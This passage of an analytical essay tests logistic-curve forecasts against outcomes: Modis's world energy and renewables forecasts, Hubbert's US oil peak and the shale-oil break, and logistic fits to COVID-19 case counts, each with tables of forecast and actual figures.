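On the new definition, the world used about 601 EJ in 2025. Modis's 2019 forecast was equivalent to 607 EJ and the update's was 620 EJ, so the first would seem about 1% too high and the second about 3% too high.

The old figure has to be reconstructed. DB2 (2026), a contributor to an online investment forum, copied the Review's 2025 totals of 201 EJ of oil, 151 EJ of gas, 166 EJ of coal and 32,202 terawatt-hours of electricity. Solar supplied 8.7% of the electricity, or 2,800 terawatt-hours (10.1 EJ). Our World in Data's *Share of primary energy consumption that comes from oil* (2026) shows the old conversion, which divides the electricity by the efficiency of a typical power station. At 40% efficiency, solar comes to 25 EJ, wind to 24 EJ and nuclear power to about 26 EJ.

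DieselNet gives hydropower's share as 2.7% in 2024 on the new definition. If that share was unchanged in 2025, hydropower would be about 40 EJ on the old definition. Biomass, geothermal energy and biofuels are the least certain part, at perhaps 10 to 16 EJ. This brings the total to about 645 EJ.

| Energy in 2025 (EJ) | Forecast from data to 2017 | Forecast from data to 2020 | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|---|
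| Coal | 176 | 157 | 166 |
| Oil | 196 | 175 | 201 |
| Gas and hydropower | 199 | 202 | 191 |
| Nuclear power | 26 | 27 | 26 |
| Other renewables | 10 | 59 | about 62 |
| Total | 607 | 620 | about 645 |

Both forecasts of the total were too low, by about 6% and 4%. The upper limits of his 90% ranges for 2025 were 626 EJ and 631 EJ. The actual total exceeds both limits at any assumed power-station efficiency between 38% and 41%, the values the old Review used. The two misses count as one because the forecasts use almost the same historical data. The miss is still notable because it came only five to eight years after the data ended, and the forecasts extend to 2050.

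### Renewables, and solar against wind

Modis's forecast of the renewable share in 2025 rose from 1.6% in the first paper to 10% in the update. The actual share was 9% or 10% under the old definition and about 6% under the new one. The update seems to have corrected a large error, but one that probably had little to do with logistic curves.

Wind and solar power grew fivefold over the decade to 2025, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). Working backwards, the two together must have supplied about 10 EJ in 2015 on the old definition, as much as Modis's first paper, with data to 2017, forecast for all renewables in 2025. He seems to have left wind and solar out by mistake, although he lists them in the text. In the update, geothermal energy, biomass and the other small sources make up 1.5% of the total in 2025, close to the 1.6% he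 had forecast for all renewables.

If so, the paper's main finding about renewables was wrong from the start. Modis concluded that they were taking share only from nuclear power and would overtake it in the late 2030s. By 2025 they supplied more than twice as much energy as nuclear power under the old definition. The straight line on his graph did not show that most of the renewable energy was missing.

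The update's forecast of solar against wind was much more accurate. Modis expected solar to overtake wind after 2024 and to supply 43% of renewable energy in 2025, against 41% for wind. The Energy Institute reports that solar passed wind for the first time in 2025, generating 8.7% of the world's electricity against wind's 8.4%. Modis forecast 26 EJ for solar, close to the actual figure of about 25 EJ, and his forecast of 24 EJ for wind matched the actual figure. Solar was well behind wind when his data ended, so a forecast of unchanged shares would have been wrong.

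The same update did badly on fossil fuels. It forecast that coal and oil together would fall to 332 EJ in 2025, but they reached 367 EJ, and each fuel set a record. The forecast for oil alone was 13% too low. Modis had based the line for coal and oil on data from 2012 to 2020, so the data ended in the year when the pandemic cut oil use sharply. His first paper used older data and a faulty figure for renewables, but its forecast for coal and oil together was only 1% too high.

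The forecast for wind may soon fail too. Modis expects wind to peak at about 27 EJ around 2030 and then decline, as solar takes more than 90% of the renewable market by 2050. Wind generation grew by 8.2% in 2025, and two more years at that rate would take it above 28 EJ. Solar can keep gaining share without wind shrinking, but only if renewables as a whole grow faster than he expects.

Modis forecasts that solar will supply 200 EJ in 2050, about 26% of all energy. That is equivalent to about 22 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly a quarter of Wagenvoort's median forecast of 80 trillion. Both forecasters use S-curves, but Modis limits solar to a share of a market whose total size he forecast first, and that forecast proved too low within five years.

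## Forecasts of United States oil production

Oil seems better suited to a curve with a ceiling than population or total energy use. A country has only so much oil underground, and geologists can estimate the amount without looking at a production curve. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert used such an estimate to forecast that United States oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, and other forecasters later applied his method to many regions and to the whole world.

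### Counting squares

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, begins by observing that production of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and that the area under a graph of yearly production is the total amount extracted. The amount of recoverable oil therefore determines the area under the completed curve, but not its shape.

Hubbert estimated the peak by counting rectangles under the production curve on graph paper. On his graph for the United States, each rectangle represented 25 billion barrels, so an estimated total of 150 billion barrels allowed six rectangles under the curve. Past production had already filled slightly more than two. Production was still rising, so the peak had to be higher than the current level, but delaying it by more than a few years would leave too little oil for the long decline afterward. He thought it almost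 impossible to draw a curve that differed much from his own, which peaked in about 1965.

If the running total follows a logistic curve, yearly production is bell-shaped and peaks when half the oil is gone. Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand and based them on the logistic equation only in later work, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. But the equation gives almost the same dates. By the end of 1955 the country had extracted 52.5 billion barrels, 2.42 billion of them in that year. For a total of M billion barrels, the growth rate must then be

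a = 2.42 / (52.5(1 − 52.5/M))

and the peak comes ln((M − 52.5)/52.5)/a years later. The table gives the results for three totals.

| Recoverable oil (billion barrels) | Peak year | Output at the peak (billion barrels a year) | Output in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1965 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 1972 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 1984 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Actual | 1970 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

### The estimate and the curve

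The date of the peak depended mainly on the estimate of recoverable oil. Hubbert took a figure of 110 billion barrels for oil on land from L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil, raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods were improving, and added 20 billion for oil offshore. The total of 150 billion gave a peak in 1965, but production rose by another 23% over the next five years, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010*. Hubbert also calculated the peak in case his total was 50 billion barrels too low, and got about 1970, the date that made him famous. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest* calls the extra 50 billion arbitrary.

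Forecasters could hardly have estimated the ceiling from past production. Cumulative production doubled between 1939 and 1955, an average increase of 4.4% a year, and it grew by 4.8% in 1955. Percentage growth on a logistic curve always falls, so a fit to those sixteen years would probably have given no ceiling. Growth had been faster before 1930, so a fit to the whole series might have produced one, but the estimate would have depended on how the forecaster weighted the Depression and the war.

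A more accurate estimate of total oil production would have worsened the forecast of the peak year. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez, one of Hubbert's critics, cited the Department of the Interior's view that 300 billion barrels was a reasonable estimate. Deming puts cumulative production at 239 billion barrels by 2021, and it had reached about 258 billion by the end of 2025. At the current rate it will pass 300 billion in the mid-2030s. As Deming points out, Gonzalez's figure was therefore much closer than Hubbert's, but a logistic curve based on it would have put the peak in 1984.

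Hubbert predicted the date of the peak correctly, even though his estimate of total production was too low, because production fell much more slowly than it had risen. By the end of 1970 the country had extracted roughly 95 billion barrels, nearly half of Hubbert's 200 billion, and a logistic curve peaks at half its total. In 2008, before shale made much difference, output was 1.8 billion barrels, about two thirds more than a logistic curve with a total of 200 billion predicts. Cumulative production reached 200 billion barrels at around that time. Hubbert had expected better recovery methods to slow the decline without moving the peak, and he was right about this until 2008.

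### Other regions

In 2007, the energy researcher Adam Brandt tested the bell shape on 139 oil-producing regions, from single American states to whole continents. He fitted six models, some of them asymmetric, to each region. In most regions past their peak, output had fallen more slowly than it had risen, as it had in the United States. A symmetric curve will tend to underestimate later production in such regions even if it gets the date of the peak right.

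Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s Unreliability-1* reports that Hubbert's method also underestimated how much oil would come from two of the country's main oil areas, the San Joaquin Valley in California and the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. The Permian Basin now produces about half of all American crude.

Production can also follow a bell curve when a resource isn't running out. Deming cites the geologist Peter McCabe, who showed that production of anthracite coal in Pennsylvania closely followed a symmetric Hubbert curve. Plenty of anthracite remains, and production fell because demand fell. If falling demand can produce the same curve as depletion, the area under the curve doesn't have to equal the amount that was originally in the ground.

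### Forecasts of a world peak

For the world, Hubbert assumed 1,250 billion barrels of recoverable oil and a peak rate two and a half times the 1956 rate, which put the peak in about 2000. Production kept growing, from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018, according to Deming.

Later forecasters often took the total from the curve itself. If yearly production is P and the running total is Q, the logistic equation gives

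P/Q = a(1 − Q/M)

so a plot of P/Q against Q is a straight line that reaches zero when Q equals the ceiling. This method, known as Hubbert linearization, needs no geological estimate. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert’s Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* describes how Kenneth Deffeyes, a former associate of Hubbert, used it to calculate that the world had passed its halfway point on 16 December 2005. The precision of the date is remarkable given how much small errors can move a fitted ceiling.

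His forecast seemed correct for a while. *A Tale of Four Predictions* (Resilience, November 2006) reported that two measures of world oil production had been flat or down since December 2005. But production later rose again, and the world used a record amount of oil in 2025. A year of flat output was not evidence of a permanent peak, just as the low American census count of 1940 was not evidence of a lower population ceiling.

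Sandberg and colleagues took a long series of such forecasts from a list on Wikipedia and plotted the year each was published against the year given for the start of the decline in world production. They found that forecasters kept predicting a peak in the near future while production continued to increase. They consider this a telling failure because the data are good and the amount of oil is finite. However, some of the forecasters didn't fit an S-curve, so the record doesn't show that the logistic caused the failure. Some also expected a later peak, and Mohr and Evans, in *Peak Oil*, cite dates from 2004 to 2047.

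World oil production will presumably peak one day, and so many dates have been predicted that someone will have named the right year. That success will be weak evidence for the method used. The same caution applies to Hubbert's successful forecast of the 1970 peak in United States production, which looks less impressive because his world forecast in the same paper failed.

### The shale break

By the early 2000s, US oil production seemed to fit a bell curve well. Modis fitted a logistic to cumulative production since 1920 and found that monthly production had followed the curve's slope closely until about 2008, when the total had reached 80% of the curve's ceiling. Companies then began producing large amounts of oil from shale and other dense rock by drilling horizontally and cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid (hydraulic fracturing, or fracking). Production more than doubled in a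 decade and passed the 1970 record in 2018.

This was much more than a fluctuation around the curve. By 2008 the data covered 80% of the fitted curve and nearly 200 billion barrels had been extracted, so the ceiling must have been around 245 billion. Cumulative production passed that level in about 2023 and now grows by nearly 5 billion barrels a year. Modis's error tables give an uncertainty of only a few per cent for a smooth running total at that coverage.

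Even the states that Hubbert had used as examples later departed from his curve. He described Ohio's production as rising, peaking in about 1896 and then declining steadily. Deming notes that Ohio passed its old record in 2019, with more than 27 million barrels. It produced 51 million in 2025, according to EIA state figures.

To repair the forecast, Modis treated fracking as a "mutation" and fitted separate logistic curves to conventional and fracked oil. Fracked oil's share of production rose along a fairly straight Fisher-Pry line and passed 50% at the end of 2015. Both logistic fits were excellent, but the data covered 85% of the conventional curve and only 30% of the fracked one. The conventional curve had its midpoint in June 1976, six years after production actually peaked. Modis put the midpoint for fracked oil in February 2021, and his yearly forecasts imply a ceiling of about 40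 billion barrels for it.

### The score so far

Modis's data ended in April 2018. The next table compares his forecasts with actual production. The actual figures come from EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018, surpassing the previous record* (2019), its *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* for 2019, and its state-by-state table for later years.

| Year | Forecast (million barrels) | Actual | Error |
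|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,257 | 4,000 | +6% |
| 2019 | – | 4,495 | – |
| 2020 | 4,055 | 4,149 | −2% |
| 2021 | – | 4,129 | – |
| 2022 | – | 4,382 | – |
| 2023 | – | 4,724 | – |
| 2024 | – | 4,844 | – |
| 2025 | 2,900 | 4,959 | −42% |

Modis forecast the equivalent of 7.9 million barrels a day for 2025, only seven years after his data ended. Actual production was 13.6 million, 71% higher. Assuming production would stay at its 2018 level would have given an error of 19%, less than half as large.

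The error is larger than his 95% ranges can explain. At the upper ends of those ranges, the ceiling for fracked oil is 30% higher than the fitted one and the midpoint comes a year and a half later. With the growth rate unchanged, the curve then gives about 3.3 billion barrels of fracked oil in 2025. Conventional oil brings the total to 4.2 billion, and actual production was 18% above that.

The accurate forecast for 2020 is weak evidence in his favour, because the pandemic cut production that year. In 2019, the United States produced more than he had forecast for either 2018 or 2020.

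Modis fitted the running total of fracked oil, and that total may still be close to his curve. If fracking kept the 60% share of production that he forecast for 2018, it had yielded about 33 billion barrels by the end of 2025, almost exactly what the curve gives. The totals agree because production fell below the curve during the pandemic and then rose above it, so the running total hides the error, as it did in the Nobel forecast. At a 60% share, fracking yielded about 3 billion barrels in 2025, nearly 50% more than he forecast, and at that pace the running total will pass 40 billion in 2028.

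### Conventional oil after the split

If fracking was a separate species, conventional production should have continued along its old curve. Modis acknowledged that conventional production had risen above that curve between June 2012 and March 2017, and suggested that the conventional industry had increased its efforts when a new technology threatened it. He thought production had then returned to the curve.

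His own table casts doubt on this. In it, conventional production falls 37% in two years, from 1,700 million barrels in 2018 to 1,075 million in 2020, and then only 20% over the next five years. The 2018 figure can't be on the same smooth curve as the others. It probably reflects actual production early that year, in which case conventional production was still far above its curve.

Modis forecast that the United States would produce 864 million barrels of conventional oil in 2025. The state figures don't separate conventional from fracked oil, but Alaska, California and federal waters in the Gulf together produced about 940 million barrels that year, very little of it from shale. This is already 9% above his forecast for the whole country, and it excludes conventional wells in other states such as Texas and Oklahoma.

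The decline may also pause or reverse in some of these places. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) attributes higher output in the Gulf mainly to four large projects that had started within the past year. Alaska's production is growing after decades of decline, and EIA (2026) expects two new projects to raise it by 13% in 2027.

### The forecast for 2030

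Modis forecast production of 1,338 million barrels for 2030, or 3.7 million a day. The October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 13.9 million barrels a day in 2026 and 14.3 million in 2027. If that forecast is right, production would have to fall by 36% a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach Modis's figure. It fell by a total of 13% in the five years after the 1970 peak.

Reuters' *US crude output to fall next decade on sub-$70 Brent price forecast* (2026) reports that the EIA's April outlook has production declining until the mid-2030s and still at 12.4 to 12.7 million barrels a day in 2050. Modis forecast about 0.7 million for that year, almost none of it from fracking. The EIA's figures aren't a neutral standard for judging his forecasts, since its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) describes its cases as projections under stated assumptions and warns that the baseline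 isn't necessarily the most likely one. However, no plausible error in those figures would make his 2030 forecast accurate.

The agency's short-term forecasts have changed a lot too. In February 2026 it expected production to fall to 13.32 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Rigzone's *EIA Still Sees USA Oil Output Falling Next Year* (2026). By October its forecast for 2027 was a million barrels a day higher. Between the two forecasts, fighting in the Middle East had cut exports from the region and raised prices. American crude averaged $65 a barrel in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026, while the average Permian well needed between $63 and $69 to cover its costs.

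This responsiveness to price is a problem for Modis's rule of leaving prices out. The rule may be sensible for choosing what to fit, but the price also determines which oil is worth extracting, and so changes the size of the niche. Oil that costs $75 a barrel to produce enters the niche when the price rises from $65 to $84.

Modis recognized that his forecast for fracking would be hard to believe, since companies had drilled many wells they had not yet completed. He suggested that if production did collapse, opposition from environmentalists might be largely responsible. He had no separate evidence that this opposition would be strong enough, and production rose.

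### What a forecaster could have known in 2005

A forecaster in 2005 could not have predicted the rise of shale oil from production figures, because the techniques behind it had not yet affected them. Output had been falling for most of the previous 35 years, and a logistic curve fitted cumulative production extremely well.

But the clearest reason to distrust the ceiling was in Hubbert's 1956 paper, which discusses Illinois. Production there peaked in about 1910 and declined for a quarter of a century. Then companies began to search with seismographs, which can find oil-bearing structures under the glacial debris that covers most of the state. Production reached a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first. A curve fitted to Illinois in 1930 would have failed the same way the national curve later did.

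Hubbert knew this and expected Illinois to have a third cycle. In his writings of the 1940s and 1960s, he also accepted that a resource's production could peak several times. Deming's conclusion that a forecast from a single curve never had any predictive value goes too far, because Hubbert's estimate of the peak was useful for fourteen years and the decline lasted for another 38. But Hubbert had no good reason to assume that the country would behave like Ohio instead of Illinois.

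The ceiling of 150 billion barrels in the 1956 paper covered only oil that companies could extract with the methods of the time, which recovered about a third of the oil in a reservoir. The physical limit was therefore several times higher, and a new extraction method could raise the ceiling towards it.

By 2005 the United States had produced about 190 billion barrels of oil and was still adding nearly 2 billion a year. At that rate, it would soon exceed Hubbert's higher estimate of total production. That June, Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model* (2005) observed that forecasts of world and regional peaks made with his method had usually failed. Companies in Texas were already combining horizontal drilling with fracking to extract natural gas from shale, but whether this would work for oil, and at what price, was still uncertain.

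A careful forecaster could therefore have used the curve to predict production with existing methods, and added that a new method might start another curve at any time. This forecast would have been honest but of little use to someone deciding in 2005 whether to build an oil import terminal. The likely error from the fit was small, but the risk of a new method was large and unquantified.

### Whether splitting repairs a forecast

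Dividing a series after a break can make sense. Fracked and conventional oil come from different rock, require different extraction methods, and have separate production statistics. Modis's split describes the years up to 2018 far better than a single curve does, but it was bound to fit better because it has twice as many parameters and he chose where to divide the series after seeing the break.

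The split replaced one curve at 80% coverage with two, at 85% and 30%. Most of the growth was in the curve at 30%, so the forecast depended on the part of the data least able to support it. That curve's fitted midpoint was less than three years after the end of the data, as expected, since early fits tend to put the turning point close to the present.

Hubbert's data covered a similar share of the curve. In 1956 the country had extracted 35% of his lower estimate of total production and 26% of his higher one. He got the date of the peak roughly right using a ceiling that came from geologists. Modis took his ceiling for fracked oil from the fit and expected a collapse that didn't happen. Two forecasts are too few to show that outside estimates work better, and Hubbert's ceiling was also too low. But the results are consistent with the mathematics of early data, which implies that a new curve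 needs an outside estimate of its ceiling. For shale, this would mean estimating how much oil the rock contains, how much of it a well can recover and what price would make drilling worthwhile.

A forecaster could now split the series again, with one logistic curve for the Permian Basin and another for the rest of the country's shale. Annual production rose by 810 million barrels between 2020 and 2025, and New Mexico and Texas, where the basin lies, accounted for 94% of the increase. North Dakota, an early centre of the shale boom, produced slightly less in 2025 than in 2020. Both curves would probably fit well, but the Permian curve would again be fitted to growth that hasn't clearly levelled off, with no ceiling from outside the series. If it failed, the forecaster could make a further split, between the basin's Midland and Delaware parts.

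## Forecasts of epidemics

An epidemic forecast can fail within weeks, whereas Hubbert's ceiling for American oil took about fifty years to fail. The cause of growth is also clearer than for energy or population, since infected people infect others. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, researchers fitted logistic curves to the case counts of dozens of countries and could soon check the forecasts against new counts.

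### Why an outbreak levels off

If infected people stay infectious forever and mix at random with everyone else, new infections are proportional to both the number of people infected and the share still uninfected. The number infected then follows the logistic equation, with the whole population as its ceiling.

Real patients recover or die, so epidemiologists usually start from the SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infected and removed. Cumulative cases still follow an S-curve, because growth slows as susceptible people run out, but it isn't exactly logistic. Wu, Darcet and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak*, describe the logistic as a second-order approximation to the growth phase of the SIR model. It matches the initial growth rate and the first slowing, but not what follows. If each early case infects R0 others, the matching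 logistic has a ceiling of

2(R0 − 1)/(2R0 − 1)

of the population. For an R0 of 2 that is 67%, while the SIR model eventually infects 80%. A logistic fitted to perfect early data from this outbreak would therefore put the ceiling about a sixth too low.

Growth in the first wave of COVID-19 slowed mainly because people met less often, not because susceptible people ran out. Spain's first wave levelled off at roughly 200,000 confirmed cases, or 0.4% of the population. Even if ten times as many people had caught the virus, 96% would still have been susceptible. Boumans (2021), in *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, also thought it most likely that the virus had infected only a small part of the susceptible population.

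A slowdown of this kind can reverse, and its ceiling depends on what people do next. If contacts fall until each infected person infects an average of 0.8 others, 1,000 current infections lead to 800 more, then 640, and so on, for a total of 4,000 new infections. If the average is 0.9, the total is 9,000. If it is 1.1, the epidemic keeps growing until susceptible people run out.

*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) adds confinement to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, so the share still circulating falls gradually towards p/(p + q). Confinement stops the epidemic only if R0 times that share is below 1. With an R0 of 3, each case infects 0.9 others if 30% of people are left in circulation, which is low enough to stop the epidemic, but 1.2 if 40% are. Growth slows at first in both cases, so a bend in the curve is poor evidence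 that an epidemic is coming under control. A logistic curve fitted to the bend will have a ceiling either way.

### China's first wave

Logistic curves described China's first wave well in retrospect. Wu and his colleagues studied the provinces outside Hubei, where the outbreak began, because Hubei had underreported its early cases and changed its definition of a case. The other provinces had 13,172 cases by 10 March 2020. Their daily growth rate did not follow the logistic equation in January, but from the beginning of February it fell almost linearly as total cases rose, as the equation requires.

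The same data were much less useful for forecasting. Wu and his colleagues refitted a more flexible version of the logistic to data ending between 5 and 30 days before 22 February. The early forecasts varied widely and tended to be too high. The range of forecasts narrowed only after daily cases had peaked.

China's quick decline after the peak was also unusual. In western Europe, cases fell much more slowly than they had risen, so a symmetric curve fitted around the peak would have predicted too early an end to the outbreak. Wu and colleagues suggest that cases fell faster in China because the country imposed strict measures early and kept them in place throughout.

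### The one-third threshold

In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Tátrai and Várallyay used the finished Chinese outbreaks to decide when to trust a fit elsewhere. Very early fits put the ceiling 10 to 50 times too high. Once the estimates had come down from there, they proposed the following rules, where coverage is the latest count divided by the fitted ceiling:

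- Well below a third, the fitted ceiling may be 5 to 30 times too high, or more.
- Between a third and a half, it is at most twice the true one.
- At a half, it is 1.3 to 1.7 times the true one.
- Above a half, the error is moderate.

They then fitted data up to 27 March 2020 for most of the world. The next table lists six forecasts that passed the threshold, alongside confirmed cases on 24 July. The case counts come from Wu and colleagues, and most are converted from cases per million people.

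| Country | Fitted ceiling | Apparent coverage | Cases by 24 July | Cases relative to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 272,177 | 37% | 4.03 million | 15 times |
| Sweden | 5,818 | 53% | 79,000 | 14 times |
| Peru | 1,187 | 53% | 370,000 | 310 times |
| Brazil | 5,288 | 65% | 2.3 million | 430 times |
| Pakistan | 1,650 | 83% | 270,000 | 160 times |
| Belarus | 113 | 83% | 67,000 | 590 times |

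The ceilings for these countries were far too low, whereas the rules covered only the risk that they might be too high. The two countries with the highest apparent coverage had some of the largest errors. Tátrai and Várallyay had assumed that testing and social behaviour would stay constant, a strong assumption in the first weeks of a pandemic. They gave no forecast for South Korea, where the trend had broken after about 50 days. In Guangdong, where a second wave was beginning, the latest count was already about 5% above the fitted ceiling.

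The threshold looks better in countries whose first wave soon ended. Five of them passed it: Germany, Switzerland, Greece, Ireland and Thailand. Their typical error in the ceiling was 28%, measured against curves that Debecker and Modis later fitted to the nearly complete waves. For twelve countries that failed the threshold, it was 78%. So coverage was somewhat informative, but nobody could have known in March which first waves would end soon.

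Forecasts for India show how unstable such early fits were. *Prediction of number of cases expected and estimation of the final size* (2020) estimated a final total of 111,185 cases from data up to 24 March. With three more days of data, Tátrai and Várallyay estimated 16,493, and their rules correctly classed that estimate as unreliable. India had nearly 1.3 million cases by 24 July.

### A forecast for the world

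Much more data was available by June, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) still put the ceiling far too low in *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning*. Using data up to 16 June, when the world had about 8 million confirmed cases, they forecast a total of 14.12 million and a peak in late October. The count had passed 15.5 million by 24 July, and Sandberg and colleagues point out that by September 2021 it was at least ten times the forecast.

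Part of the problem was how Wang and his colleagues chose the ceiling. They fitted a logistic, then passed a ceiling to Prophet, a forecasting program that drew the final curve. If growth had already passed its fastest point, which is the midpoint of a logistic, they set the ceiling to the fitted curve's value 20 days after the data ended. Suppose a country has just reached the midpoint, with a growth rate of 0.05 a day. Twenty days later the logistic is at 73% of the fitted ceiling, so this rule would cut more than a quarter off a forecast that was probably already too low.

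Wang and colleagues judged Brazil to be among the countries past their fastest growth. They forecast about 1.7 million cases there by the end of the epidemic, but it had 2.3 million by 24 July. They acknowledged that all their forecasts assumed case numbers would reach a maximum.

### Scores for 251 regions

*Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (Kriston, 2020) is the broadest test. Kriston fitted a five-parameter asymmetric logistic curve to data from 251 countries and regions up to 29 March 2020, and published the forecasts in early April. He assumed that outbreaks in different places would be similar, so data from other places could inform the estimates for regions with little data.

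| Horizon | Average absolute error | Forecast over 3 times the actual count | Forecast under a third of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 109% | 7.2% of regions | 12.4% of regions |
| One month | 213% | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Two months | 425% | 19.5% | 28.7% |

After two weeks, about four fifths of the forecasts were within a factor of three of the actual figure, but after two months only about half were. A few very high forecasts dominate the average error, because a forecast can be any amount too high but never more than 100% too low.

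Kriston calls the accuracy surprising, given that the typical region had only 25 days of data. He reports that the forecasts explained 93% of the variation in counts after two months. But that figure was calculated on a logarithmic scale across regions of very different sizes, so a forecaster who knew only which regions already had large outbreaks would also have done well. Kriston did not compare the model with a simpler method, so the trial doesn't show how much the S-shape contributed.

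The forecasts were furthest off for countries that controlled the virus unusually well or badly. After two months the forecast for Austria was four times too high and the one for Switzerland almost three times. Bangladesh had about 440 times as many cases as forecast and Belarus about 110 times. The forecast for the United States was about 50% too high, much closer than the ceiling of 272,177 estimated from almost the same data. Drawing on other outbreaks may have improved the US forecast, as evidence from other technologies helped Wagenvoort, but it made the model poor at forecasting unusual countries.

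### Predicting the turning point

Castro and his colleagues asked whether a forecaster could predict when an epidemic would peak. They fitted their confinement model to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past data closely, and it gave a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak and a 74% chance that they would slow the epidemic without stopping it.

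Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and active cases peaked around 18 April. Because the measures changed, that peak doesn't show whether 26% was a good estimate.

The uncertainty would have remained even with better data. Castro and his colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data from a simulated epidemic that confinement could not stop. The possible paths still spread widely, and the fit gave a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

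Forecasts remained uncertain even once the epidemic reached its peak. A forecast made on the day of the peak was noticeably off about two weeks later. Three weeks after the peak, the estimate of when active cases would fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

### Debecker and Modis on flattening the curve

In *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, a 2020 preprint that became a journal article in 2021, Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to outbreaks in 25 countries that had completed more than 95% of their first or main wave by mid-May 2020. For each outbreak, they also fitted an early curve using only data up to the day with the most new cases. They did not try to fit overall curves to Sweden, Poland or the United States outside New York, where daily cases had stayed on a plateau.

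The overall curves were flatter than the early ones and had higher ceilings. Debecker and Modis treated the difference in ceilings as extra infections caused by flattening the curve, and asked whether flattening might have caused deaths. They supported this with the correlation between growth rates and ceilings in their 1994 simulations, but that correlation comes from errors in fitting, not from slowing a disease.

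The early ceilings also don't show what would have happened without a lockdown. In most of these countries, the peak came 8 to 19 days after the lockdown began, so the lockdown had already affected the data. A country that acted late could have both a large outbreak and a long decline even if flattening reduced infections.

The SIR model predicts that flattening the curve reduces total infections. With an R0 of 3, an unchecked epidemic infects about 94% of people, and permanently reducing contacts by a third lowers this to 80%. *The changing epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2* also lists fewer infections after the peak as a benefit of flattening. Daud (2021), in *Comment on “Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19”*, found that studies contradicted one another on the total number of infections. Debecker and Modis's advice to act early and decisively doesn't depend on which studies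 are right.

Their table is more useful as a test of their own error ranges, which were much too narrow for forecasts made at the peak. They expected the early ceilings to be accurate to ±20% with 90% confidence, so two or three of the 26 should have missed by more than that. Twelve did, and all 26 were too low, typically by 18% and by 52% for the United Kingdom. Debecker and Modis attribute the gaps to government action, but the low-ceiling bias may also have contributed.

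### Later waves

Cases in Iran and Israel rose well past their forecast ceilings, even though both curves had been nearly complete. Debecker and Modis put the ceilings at 95,985 cases for Iran and 13,976 for Israel. By 24 July, about ten weeks later, Iran had about 284,000 cases and Israel about 58,000.

Wu and his colleagues identified 14 countries whose first wave had ended, and stopped their data at 5 June because their curves could not represent a second wave. By 24 July they saw a new wave or a resurgence in at least nine of the 14. In the United States, daily growth had risen from about 1% to 2% in a month. *Reconstructing and forecasting the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States*, which fitted a five-parameter logistic to two weeks of data, had forecast that rapid growth would last only until early May.

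Yule used rising percentage growth in 1925 to reject a single logistic. The same sign can reveal a new wave of an epidemic once it has begun, and a forecaster can then add another curve, as Marchetti did for populations. But a forecaster can't use either step to predict when the next wave will start or how large it will be. For COVID-19, both depended on when people resumed contact and how many were still susceptible.

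Later waves were known to be possible. University of Michigan's *With the COVID-19 curve flattening, it's time to prevent a second peak* used data from American cities in 1918–1919 to illustrate what could happen if social distancing ended too early. A forecaster who knew that history and knew that most people were still susceptible had good reason to treat any ceiling as applying to only one wave.

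### Forecasts that change behaviour

An epidemic forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *The changing epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2* describes how models of an uncontrolled epidemic, together with reports from northern Italy, London and New York, quickly led governments to impose restrictions. Because of those restrictions, nobody could check the projections against an uncontrolled epidemic. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a forecast is a success if it looks too gloomy because people acted on it.

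Optimistic forecasts can fail in the opposite way. In the earlier example, 1,000 infections led to 4,000 more if each person infected 0.8 others. If people hear that the epidemic is nearly over and relax until each infects 0.9 others, there will be 9,000 more, even though the forecast of 4,000 could have been correct if their behaviour had not changed.

This makes Modis's condition of natural circumstances hard to use. A country's first lockdown is a type of event that its earlier data don't include, so by his rule it is a valid reason to doubt the forecast. But lockdowns were common when governments most needed forecasts.

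### Logistic curves and transmission models

A transmission model can be used to project an epidemic under different levels of contact, but a logistic curve can't, because it has no term for contact. Castro and his colleagues add that logistic and Gompertz curves cannot reproduce plateaus lasting months, like those in Spain and Italy, or an epidemic that slows without stopping. A transmission model can reproduce these patterns if it allows behaviour to change.

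An SIR model that doesn't allow for changes in behaviour can be further off than a logistic curve. Wang and colleagues cite an early R0 estimate of 2.28. In a simple SIR model with no change in behaviour, this implies that about 86% of people will catch the disease, or some 285 million Americans, which is about a thousand times the logistic ceiling of 272,177. The 4.03 million confirmed cases in July were far from both, even allowing for many undetected infections. The logistic curve at least reflected the slowdown in the data, but its ceiling was too low because the slowdown didn't last.

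Adding detail to a transmission model doesn't necessarily improve it. Castro and colleagues report that a simple SIR model reproduced Wuhan's data better than one that added a latent stage between infection and illness. They also describe a more elaborate model whose very precise predictions had to be revised when new data arrived. Transmission models also have the identifiability problem, because many combinations of parameters can fit the same early cases.

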